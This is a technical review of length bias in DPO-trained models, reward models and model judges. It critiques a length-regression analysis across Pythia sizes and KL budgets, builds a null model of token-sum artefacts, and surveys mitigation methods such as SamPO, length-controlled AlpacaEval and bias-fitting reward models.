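Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model. They leave policy training, in which the language model learns from the rewards, and tests on human preferences to future work. Their rule also doesn't translate directly into a beta for DPO, because Pythia models trained with the same beta ended up at very different KL divergences. They did not measure length, but they recommend a small KL budget when data is scarce, and Rafailov and colleagues found the strongest link between length and reward at small KL budgets.

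### The regression on length

For each model size and checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a separate regression:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = γ|y| + ε

Here x is a held-out prompt, y is the model's own response to it, γ is the slope and ε is the residual. The left-hand side omits the implicit reward's factor of β, but this does not affect R². The paper compared R² across models, although R² also has problems as a measure of reliance on length.

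Rafailov and colleagues found that R² was higher in weaker models, with the clearest difference between the 1B model and the other two. It was also higher under smaller KL budgets at every model size. The paper plots the R² values but doesn't state them in the text. It calls the effect of size a clear scaling law, which is a strong claim to base on three sizes when most of the difference is between one model and the other two.

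Distance from the reference model probably doesn't explain the effect of size. The 1B model had moved furthest at a given beta, so if greater distance goes with a lower R², it should have had the lowest R², but it had the highest.

The effect of the KL budget is harder to interpret. KL divergence rises almost steadily during training, so an early checkpoint from a run with a small beta can be as close to the reference model as the final checkpoint from one with a large beta. The regressions include both kinds of checkpoint, so a high R² near the reference model might come from a large beta or just from a short period of training. If models learn to write longer answers first, as Park and colleagues suspected, length would dominate the early changes at any beta.

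The paper's wording about KL budgets is somewhat confusing. In the main text, win rate peaks early and then falls under wide budgets, but an appendix figure caption links the same decline to a "low" budget. In the passage on length, Rafailov and colleagues group small budgets with limited capacity, so "small" there presumably means a tight KL constraint.

Park and colleagues had found that smaller betas, and so wider budgets, gave longer answers. Both findings can be true, because a loosely restrained model may write longer summaries while its probabilities change in so many other ways that length accounts for a smaller share of the variation in reward.

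### The capacity hypothesis

From these two results, Rafailov and colleagues hypothesised that when capacity is limited, either by the model's capability or by a small KL budget, "the model will extrapolate more strongly based on simpler features", which can cause problems out of distribution.

The experiment suggested this idea but didn't test it. Length was the only feature in the regression, so the results give no evidence about other simple features and no comparison with a complex one. The held-out prompts were Reddit posts, like those in training. Testing the last part of the hypothesis would require unfamiliar kinds of prompts and a measure of how badly the models fail on them.

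The hypothesis does not by itself explain over-optimisation, because greater reliance on length coincided with worse over-optimisation across model sizes but not across KL budgets. The 1B model had both the highest R² and the worst over-optimisation. However, length explained most of the reward when the KL budget was narrow, whereas win rates fell when it was wide.

The length penalty is another reason to keep them apart, because it didn't fix over-optimisation in the 2.8B model and lowered the win rate in part of the KL range. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalties like this might fail because spurious features correlate with one another and are partly informative about quality. When a penalty makes length unrewarding, training can exploit another feature instead.

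They also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish a penalty that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. To tell the difference, researchers have to examine the trained model's responses and track several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Rafailov and colleagues used the trained models' responses but tracked only length, so they can't say what else the penalised model was exploiting.

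### Which preferences DPO learns first

Rafailov and colleagues cite *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) as background to the regression. Im and Li's paper comes closest to giving the hypothesis a theoretical basis, but it concerns a rather different task.

Im and Li used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say a statement such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". Each trait or belief had 500 statements that matched it and 500 that opposed it. The model represents each statement as a vector, and Im and Li call a trait or belief more *distinguishable* the further apart the average vectors of its two groups are.

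Suppose training covers several behaviours at once, and let bᵢ be the difference between the two average vectors for behaviour i. Im and Li show that the first DPO update is proportional to the mean of these differences, b̄. How much the update helps behaviour i depends on the product b̄·bᵢ, which they rescale into a *priority level*. If two behaviours have differences of (4, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (2, 0.5) and the products are 8 and 0.5. The first update therefore helps the first behaviour 16 times as much as the second, although the first behaviour's groups are only four times as far apart.

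For later steps, they prove an upper limit on how fast the weights can change, which is higher for more distinguishable behaviours. An upper limit alone doesn't prove that the model learns those behaviours faster. Another theorem partly addresses this by guaranteeing a minimum rate of improvement for a certain number of steps, provided the statements within each group don't vary too much.

The experimental results matched the theory. Across five behaviours, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable ones, both when Im and Li trained only the model's last layer and when they trained all its weights. When they trained two behaviours together, the model learned the higher-priority one faster, and the gap was larger when the priority levels were further apart. Tests on Mistral-7B gave similar results.

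Rafailov and colleagues summarise Im and Li's work as showing that DPO prioritises features by their complexity and prevalence, with length as an example. That goes beyond what Im and Li studied. They looked at how distinguishable a trait is, and a complex trait can be highly distinguishable if the model already represents it well. The answers in their task were a single yes or no, so length never varied, and both of their models had about seven billion parameters.

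It isn't clear that length would have a high priority in TL;DR either. Chosen summaries are only slightly longer than rejected ones, and the lengths of the two groups overlap heavily.

The theory is more useful for explaining the effect of the KL budget than the effect of model size. If DPO learns some features before others, and a tight budget stops the model from changing much, the earliest features will make up most of what it learns. Researchers would still have to show that length is one of those features. The argument might extend to size if a small model's vectors separate good summaries from bad ones poorly, since differences in length would then be relatively easier to distinguish. Researchers could check this by comparing the vectors of the three Pythia models.

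### Small models and shared settings

Rafailov and colleagues write that they lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters. Size and ability rise together within the Pythia family, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two matters. Pythia dates from 2023, and a recent 1B model may well write better summaries than an old one several times its size. The length regression also covers only one dataset, whose responses are short summaries.

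Another concern is that the paper gives the same learning rate and batch size for all three models. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested several preference-training methods on SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It retuned the methods for this test after finding that the best settings for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can be very different from the best ones for small models. Unsuitable settings may therefore partly explain the 1B model's low win rates and large KL divergence, and perhaps its high R².

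A search of research papers found none that repeated the length regression on newer models. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) also compares models of different sizes, but it studies learning from the prompt. The researchers put 16 examples with a length bias into the prompts of OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, leaving the weights unchanged. The models picked up the bias, but it didn't consistently grow or shrink with size, and its strength depended on the dataset. This doesn't contradict the Pythia result, since a model may learn a bias differently from its prompt than from preference training.

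## What a regression of reward on length can show

A looser restraint led to longer answers in Park and colleagues' experiments but a lower R² in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible because R² measures how much of the variation in reward length explains, not how long the answers are. A more serious problem with R² is that length can explain a large share of the variation in DPO's implicit reward even when the model has no preference for length.

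### Average length, slope and R²

Average output length describes what a model writes, while the slope and R² describe how its reward varies with length. R² depends on the slope and on everything else that makes rewards vary. For a straight line with an intercept,

R² = γ²s² / (γ²s² + e²)

where γ is the slope, s is the standard deviation of length and e is the standard deviation of the residuals, the part of the reward that the line misses.

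Suppose a model trained with a beta of 0.5 has a slope of 0.02 per token and a residual standard deviation of 0.3, and another trained with a beta of 0.05 has a slope of 0.1 and a residual standard deviation of 2.8. If the standard deviation of length is 14 tokens for both, R² is 47% for the first model and 20% for the second. The second model has five times the slope and may well write longer answers, but its R² is lower because its residuals are about nine times as large.

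The result of comparing slopes also depends on whether the reward includes the factor of beta. The slopes in this example are for the log-ratio, as in the regression by Rafailov and colleagues. For the implicit reward, which Park and colleagues used, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.005, which reverses their order.

Rafailov and colleagues plot R², although their description of weaker models as extrapolating on length "to a much higher degree" sounds like a claim about slopes. A high R² means that length predicts much of what training changed, but the change itself may be small.

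### A sum over tokens

A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ log( π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) )

Here yₜ is the t-th token and y₍<ₜ₎ are the tokens before it. Longer responses have more terms, and those terms are positive on average for a model's own responses.

In a simple example, a model chooses between two synonyms at every step. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. When the trained model picks the more likely word, the log-ratio is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. When it picks the other word, the log-ratio is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. It picks the more likely word 80% of the time, so the average is 0.19 per token. The expected log-ratio is therefore 7.7 for a 40-token response and 15.4 for an 80-token response. The longer response has twice the expected reward,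 although training has only made one synonym more likely than the other.

The average log-ratio per token can't be negative, because it is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the expected log-ratio of the sampled responses is exactly the KL divergence from the reference model. Regressing the log-ratio on length will usually give a positive slope, whether or not the model favours longer responses.

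### A null model with no preference for length

A null model shows how large this artefact could be. The calculation is an illustration original to this report. It assumes that the trained and reference models write responses of the same lengths, with a mean of 40 tokens and a standard deviation of 14, which are close to the values for chosen summaries in TL;DR.

Training changes only the wording. On the trained model's own responses, each token's log-ratio is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance v and mean v/2. The reference model's probabilities add up to one, so the average of π_ref/π over the trained model's own tokens must equal one. For a normally distributed log-ratio, this requires the mean to be half the variance.

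A response of n tokens then has an expected log-ratio of nv/2 and a variance of nv around that value. Across all responses, the KL divergence is 40 · v/2 = 20v. Differences in length contribute 14² · (v/2)² = 49v² to the variance of the log-ratio, and chance differences between tokens contribute 40v. With an intercept, therefore,

R² = 49v² / (40v + 49v²)

| v | KL divergence | Slope per token | R² with an intercept | R² without an intercept |
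|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 20% | 69% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 55% | 92% |

The last column matters because the equation in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues has a slope and a residual but no intercept. Leaving out the intercept doesn't change the best line in the null model, which passes through the origin anyway, but it can change the definition of R². The usual definition measures variation around the average reward. Some statistical software measures variation around zero when a regression has no intercept, so R² then reflects how well the line accounts for the average reward as well as for differences between responses. The paper doesn't state which definition it uses. If it uses the second, even a high R² would be weak evidence of a preference for length.

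With an intercept, the formula simplifies to

R² = c²K / (2 + c²K)

where K is the KL divergence and c is the standard deviation of length divided by its mean, here 0.35. At a KL divergence of 7 to 14, the null model reaches the 30 to 46% that Park and colleagues reported. With the more varied lengths of the HH data, where c is about 0.93, a divergence of 1 to 2 is enough. An R² in this range can therefore arise without any preference for length.

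Real tokens are not independent draws, which could lower R² considerably. For example, log-ratios might be large throughout a response on an unusual topic and small throughout a routine one. If v varies between responses with a standard deviation of half its mean, R² at a KL divergence of 20 falls from 55% to 24%. The table therefore illustrates what the sum can do but does not estimate what happened in Pythia.

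### What the null model means for the effects of budget and size

In the null model, R² rises with KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite within each model size, so the sum alone can't explain the effect of the KL budget.

A falling R² still doesn't show that length has become less important. Suppose v is the same for every response at a KL divergence of 4, but at a divergence of 20 its standard deviation across responses equals its mean. R² then falls from 20% to 9%, although neither model has any preference for length. This could happen if further training changes the model's answers to some prompts much more than to others.

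The sum is a bigger concern for the effect of size. The 1B model moved further from the reference model than the larger ones did at the same beta. If the 1B model had a KL divergence of 20 and the 6.9B model had one of 4, the null model would give R² values of 55% and 20% respectively. Size would then appear to have a strong effect at the same beta, even though it has none.

The fall in R² with distance within each size doesn't rule this out, because the checkpoints also differ in beta and length of training. We can't infer from that fall how R² would differ between two sizes at different distances, and the sum raises R² for whichever model has moved further.

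Comparing sizes at equal KL divergence would remove most, but not all, of this problem. A weaker model could plausibly be less consistent about when to stop, so its summaries would vary more in length. If this raised c from 0.35 to 0.5 for the 1B model, its R² at a divergence of 4 would be 33% instead of 20%.

### Why the dataset's own responses look different

The artefact has the opposite sign on responses written by the reference model. In the synonym example, the reference model picks each word half the time, so the average log-ratio is (0.47 − 0.92)/2, or −0.22 per token. In the null model, the average is −v/2 per token, so longer responses get lower rewards.

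Rafailov and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning teaches the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, so the average log-ratio on those responses is roughly minus the KL divergence taken over the reference model's responses. They expect this average to be negative and to fall as training proceeds. They don't apply this to length, but it implies that a model with no preference for length should appear to prefer short responses when measured on the dataset's own responses.

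Park and colleagues found little or no link on those responses, but a real preference for length may have offset the negative slope. Suppose training raises the average length from 40 to 60 tokens and also changes the wording as in the null model with v = 0.2. If lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14, the shift in length adds 20/14², or about 0.1, to the log-ratio for each extra token, whichever model produced the response. The change in wording adds another 0.1 per token on the trained model's responses and subtracts 0.1 on the reference model's, where the two effects roughly cancel.

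The slope is then about 0.2 on the model's own responses and about zero on the dataset's. R² is about 40% and 0% respectively, much like the pattern Park and colleagues reported. These numbers are invented to produce that pattern, so the match isn't evidence that Pythia changed in this way. But a single, uniform preference for length could look strong on one set of responses and absent on the other.

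This weakens the case for extrapolation, because the difference between the two sets was the main evidence for it. It could also reconcile the analysis by Moya and colleagues with the flat line on the dataset's responses. It doesn't affect the evidence that DPO made answers longer, because that evidence comes from counting tokens.

### How the sum affects training

The DPO loss contains the same sum. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this sum makes DPO depend on length independently of any bias in the data. They call each response's summed log-ratio a KL divergence, although strictly the divergence is the average of that sum over the model's own responses.

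Suppose a chosen response has 50 tokens and a rejected one has 30, and the average log-ratio is 0.01 per token in both. The log-ratios sum to 0.5 and 0.3, so the chosen response's total is 0.2 higher only because it is longer. Lu and colleagues call this an overestimated reward. When the chosen response is shorter, DPO underestimates its reward. They consider the problem specific to DPO, because an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score instead of a sum over tokens.

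Their remedy, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, and sums over only those. In this example it would compare 30 tokens with 30, which would remove the lead on average. Dividing each sum by the response's length would also remove the lead, but Lu and colleagues found that a rescaled version of this method performed worse than sampling.

To test the idea, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the first set and always shorter in the second. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set. Before this training, its average score on five benchmarks was 49.7%. Standard DPO raised the average to 51.0% with the longer chosen responses but lowered it to 40.6% with the shorter ones. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from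 37.2% to 6.0%. With SamPO, the average after training on the shorter chosen responses was 49.7%.

The experiment is good evidence that summing over tokens can do harm. It doesn't fully separate the effect of the sum from the effect of the data, because training on pairs in which the shorter response is always preferred also produces a real preference for brevity. SamPO weakens both effects.

The explanation is also less straightforward than Lu and colleagues suggest. If the average log-ratio per token is negative, as Rafailov and colleagues expect on chosen responses, the reward of a longer chosen response is underestimated, not overestimated. Overestimating the chosen response's lead over the rejected one also reduces the pair's weight in the DPO loss, although a longer response contributes more tokens to each update, which has the opposite effect.

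SamPO removes the sum's dependence on length, but this doesn't guarantee shorter output. In Pythia 2.8B trained on HH, SamPO cut the average answer from 250 tokens under DPO to 113, and the win rate against the fine-tuned model rose from 74.5% to 82.8%. On TL;DR, the win rate also rose, but the average summary grew from 54 tokens to 70.

DPO also didn't lengthen every model's answers. On the prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, Tulu 2's answers grew from 262 tokens to 372, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's stayed at about 420. Lu and colleagues think the Llama model's answers stayed the same length because its developers had already trained it with RLHF and DPO. Tulu 2 is the larger model, so a comparison across model families can easily mistake a difference in earlier training for an effect of size.

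### Regression as a correction for length

A regression can also remove the influence of length from a measurement. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and longer answers tend to win. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

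They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(chatbot wins) = σ( m + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + q )

Here m is the difference in general quality between the two models, and q accounts for how hard the instruction is for each model. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight given to length. Because tanh levels off, the first extra sentences count for more than later ones. The value of tanh is 0.76 at a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. To correct a win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero.

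Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 1 and q is zero. A chatbot whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted win rate of 59%. Removing the length term lowers that rate to 40%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model itself for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not statistically significant by the conventional threshold (p = 0.07).

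They also showed how such a regression can go wrong. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The bad answers were now short, so the regression attributed their losses to length. Correcting for length raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ brought this down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

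The same confusion can arise without anyone trying to cheat. If a small model's short summaries are also its worst, a regression on unaltered responses can't show whether the reward depends on length or quality.

Each model must also produce both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this, and that its corrected win rates can be inaccurate for models that don't. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the model would do at equal length. The paper suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers. The same requirement applies when comparing model sizes. If a 1B model writes 80-token summaries and a 6.9B model writes 40-token ones, the regression can't compare them unless their lengths overlap.

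### When the relation isn't a straight line

The relationship between length and reward may also be nonlinear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on HH, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and then trained a small neural network to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone. The resulting curve was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it sloped slightly downwards.

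If a model's reward rises steadily with length up to 100 tokens and then stays level, a regression on responses of 100 to 200 tokens will find no effect of length, while a regression on responses of up to 100 tokens will make the reward seem to depend completely on length. With lengths spread evenly from 0 to 200 tokens, a straight-line fit has an R² of 80%, even though length determines the reward exactly.

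Most TL;DR summaries are shorter than 100 tokens, so a straight line may fit them well enough. A linear fit is more doubtful for models trained on HH, whose answers averaged 250 tokens after DPO in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. However, Zhao and colleagues found their curve in reward models that give a single score, and DPO's summed log-ratio might have a different shape.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions, while still learning from the raters' choices. To measure the result without assuming a shape for the relationship between length and reward, they split the test pairs by which response was longer. The original Qwen reward model agreed with the raters on 80.7% of pairs when the chosen response was longer and on 56.9% when the rejected one was. After the correction, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%. Accuracy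 over all pairs barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%, so the length bias was almost undetectable from overall accuracy.

### A better experiment

A stronger test of the capacity hypothesis would start by having every model score the same set of responses, with several responses of widely varying length for each prompt. Differences in how much the models' own summaries vary would then no longer affect R².

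With a shared set of responses, the reward is still a sum over tokens, and the regression can't test how a model scores its own responses. To test that, researchers could run a second regression on each model's own responses, after subtracting the expected log-ratio at every token. They can calculate this expected value exactly, because it is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token probabilities at that point. In the null model, the slope of this second regression is zero.

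The researchers should compare model sizes at equal KL divergence, for example at 2, 5 and 10. To study regularisation separately, they should also compare different betas at the same divergence and after the same amount of training, as far as both can be matched.

The regression itself needs an intercept, preferably a separate one for each prompt:

rᵢⱼ = aᵢ + γnᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the reward of response j to prompt i, nᵢⱼ is its length, εᵢⱼ is the residual and aᵢ is the intercept for that prompt. The implicit reward leaves out the term β log Z(x), which differs between prompts, so implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. Without separate intercepts, the slope γ could be nonzero only because the posts that need long summaries are also the ones on which training changed the model most. The researchers should report γ as well as R² and check whether a curve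 fits better than a line.

They should also train each size several times with different random seeds and give an interval for every estimate. With 256 independent responses, an R² of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 9 percentage points on either side. That interval reflects only the choice of responses, and the R² from a second training run might differ by more.

The last step, and the only one that tests causal reliance on length, is to change length directly. Researchers could take a summary, write a longer version with the same content, and measure how much the reward changes. Any rewrite also changes the wording, so they would need a control in which they reword the summary without making it longer. They should also use several kinds of padding, because a model may penalise one filler phrase and not length in general.

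Even this experiment would need more than three model sizes to establish a scaling law. Suppose R² were 40% at 1 billion parameters, 25% at 2.8 billion and 22% at 6.9 billion. A power law that falls towards zero would miss each value by less than 3 points, well within the error for 256 responses. A power law that levels off at 21% would fit all three almost exactly. At 70 billion parameters, the first gives an R² of about 10% and the second gives 21%. A single drop between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, with no trend after it, would fit about as well. Adding more betas or checkpoints at the same three sizes would measure each point more precisely, but it wouldn't show what happens at other sizes.

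## Length bias in reward models and model judges of different sizes

A separate reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't have the artefact that comes from summing DPO's log-ratios over tokens. If small models rely on length because they can't recognise quality, small reward models should rely on it too. So should small model judges, which are language models that developers prompt to choose between two responses. Few studies vary size alone. In the closest comparison available, the smaller reward model looks more biased towards length on one measure and slightly less affected by length on another.

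### Training on length alone

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with human ratings. Stack has technical answers with upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad replies. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

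The researchers tested whether reward had risen for reasons other than length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT and Stack figures are rough, because PPO changed the lengths so much that few bins held answers from both before and after training.

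The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − | n/L − 1 |

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length, set at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, regardless of content. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the answers produced after PPO with those from the fine-tuned model PPO started from.

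| Win rate against the fine-tuned model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight fine-tuned answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement, but this doesn't show that the annotators judged answers by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary one, while training on the formula produced answers of 118 tokens that won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference because it discouraged repetitive text, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively.

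They also tripled the weight of the KL penalty in ordinary PPO. If a tighter constraint made models depend more on length, the share of the reward gained at equal length should have fallen. It fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD, but rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack. This share is not the same measure as the R² in the Pythia experiment, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the Pythia pattern doesn't carry over straightforwardly to PPO.

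### A larger reward model with similar accuracy

In these experiments, reward correlated strongly with response length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with the raters on 61.5% of pairs, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-2 13B to check whether a larger model would do better. Accuracy improved only slightly, in one case from 80% to 81.2%, and they concluded that size was not the main bottleneck. The 13B model also came from a later generation than the 7B one, so even this small gain might not be due to size.

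The check measured accuracy, not reliance on length, and their other results show that reliance on length can change while accuracy stays the same. On RLCD, they added training pairs in which the preferred answer was written for the prompt and the rejected answer was written for a different prompt. Accuracy stayed at 80%, but the correlation with length fell from 0.67 to 0.43. A 13B model with nearly the same accuracy as a 7B model could therefore rely on length more, less or equally.

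Singhal and colleagues also tracked each training pair over several epochs. The reward models barely distinguished the two answers in most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. They think length bias emerges because reward models can't learn clear features from most of the data. This resembles the capacity hypothesis, but the limit may be in the data rather than the model. If most comparisons are too noisy for a model to learn anything else from them, a larger model would have the same few easy examples to learn from.

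Length bias also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. The scores of a reward model trained on harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, possibly because refusals are often both short and harmless. PPO with that reward did not lengthen answers.

### Length and information in model judges

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how a judge responds to padding by pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which adds length but no information. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tripled answers won less than 50% of comparisons with the originals, so the judge did not reward length for its own sake.

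Longer answers won more often when the extra length added information. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%, and Llama 3 70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%. The researchers conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information in an answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy.

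The copy-paste test is useful for comparing judges of different sizes, because a judge that can't detect repetition might rate the tripled answer as more thorough. GPT-4's result doesn't establish how a much smaller judge would behave, but it shows that a correlation between length and win rate in a weak judge could arise either because the judge favours length or because it detects useful detail but misses other aspects of quality.

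Hu and colleagues also varied the size of the models being judged, comparing Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO. DPO raised win rates more on standard AlpacaEval than on a version in which the reference answer was similar in length to the model's. Some of the apparent benefit of DPO therefore came from longer answers.

### Current reward models and padded answers

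*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models, four recent ones with 0.6 or 8 billion parameters and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each grade-school maths question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184 and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

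Padding the correct answer changed the accuracy of all five models. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time without padding, which is no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time with it. Padding lowered the accuracy of the four recent models by between 7.5 and 25 points, so in some cases a wrong answer outscored a right one because the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

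The same recent models still gave higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench 2, a general test set. For the 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rank correlation between reward and length on this set was 0.37, although padding lowered the model's accuracy on the maths test by 25 points. A positive correlation on unaltered responses therefore did not predict the effect of changing length. Longer responses in a varied test set may be better in other ways, or length may matter differently outside mathematics.

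Other biases remain. The five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five sometimes preferred answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, even on questions they had ranked correctly without the suggestion, at rates from 24% to 63%. Scores also varied with the position of the right answer in a list of options and with how closely the wording resembled that of particular language models.

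The paper sorts these biases by a definition of simplicity based on the model's internal vectors. A bias has low complexity if removing a single direction, or a few, mostly corrects it. For length, the researchers average the vectors for padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones and rescale the result to a unit vector p. They then replace each vector h with

h − (p·h)p

which removes the component of h along p. This raised the 8B Qwen model's accuracy on padded answers from 71.0% to 81.4% and left its accuracy on concise answers almost unchanged. Hedging and position also responded to this treatment, but agreement with users did not, because removing its direction also removed useful information.

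### A 0.6B and an 8B model from the same family

Two of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another* share a training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but have Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The paper doesn't compare them to test the effect of size, but its results allow that comparison.

| Measure | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with concise correct answers | 79.3% | 84.9% |
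| Accuracy with padded correct answers | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Correlation of reward and length, RewardBench 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correlation among answers to one prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Correlation among answers to one question, grade-school maths | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Points of accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 30.6 | 23.1 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 43.1% | 23.7% |

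On RewardBench 2, the smaller model's scores are more closely related to length, as the capacity hypothesis would predict, but the difference nearly disappears among answers to the same prompt. In the padding test, the larger model loses slightly more accuracy, 13.9 points compared with 11.8. This test is the best evidence here about whether length causally affects the scores, and it does not support the idea that the smaller model relies more on length. However, padding the answers may also have introduced clumsy or repetitive passages that the larger model was better at detecting.

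The smaller model does worse on hedging and on agreement with users, but the gap is widest for agreement, which the paper counts as a complex bias. The smaller model may therefore be a less accurate reward model overall, rather than one that is especially prone to relying on simple features. The agreement rates also come from somewhat different questions, because each model's rate covers only the questions it could already answer.

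Length may be a less simple feature in the smaller model. After removing one direction from each model's internal vectors, the researchers trained a classifier on what remained to tell padded answers from concise ones. It ranked a padded answer above a concise one 77% of the time in the 0.6B model and 66% in the 8B model, where chance is 50%. Information about length seems to be spread over more directions in the smaller model, so removing one leaves more of it behind.

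### Shortcuts that are not about length

Unlike the length regressions, experiments on reward models for images and text include a test on unfamiliar data. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on three datasets of questions about images. The 8B models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new examples from the dataset each was trained on, but 68.1% on the other two datasets.

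Much of what the models had learned didn't require the image. When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, removing the images from both stages lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points. To find out whether these text-only shortcuts caused the failures on unfamiliar test sets, the researchers split each of those sets by whether a text-only model answered correctly. The full model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower where the text-only model failed. Some of those examples may have been harder, but a gap this large suggests that the full model still depended heavily on the text.

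Length was only a small part of the problem. The chosen answer was longer in 31.5% of pairs in one dataset and 67.8% in another, so a preference for longer answers would have hurt accuracy in the first and helped in the second. When the researchers balanced length in the test sets, the text-only models remained highly accurate. In one dataset, the creators had made the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, and the models apparently learned to penalise descriptions that the question hadn't asked for.

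The remedy of Li and colleagues is to train a text-only model alongside the full one and give each pair the weight

Lₜ / (L + Lₜ)

where L is the full model's loss on that pair and Lₜ is the text-only model's. With a full-model loss of 0.3, a pair gets a weight of 0.25 if the text-only loss is 0.1 and 0.75 if it is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on pairs for which the text isn't enough.

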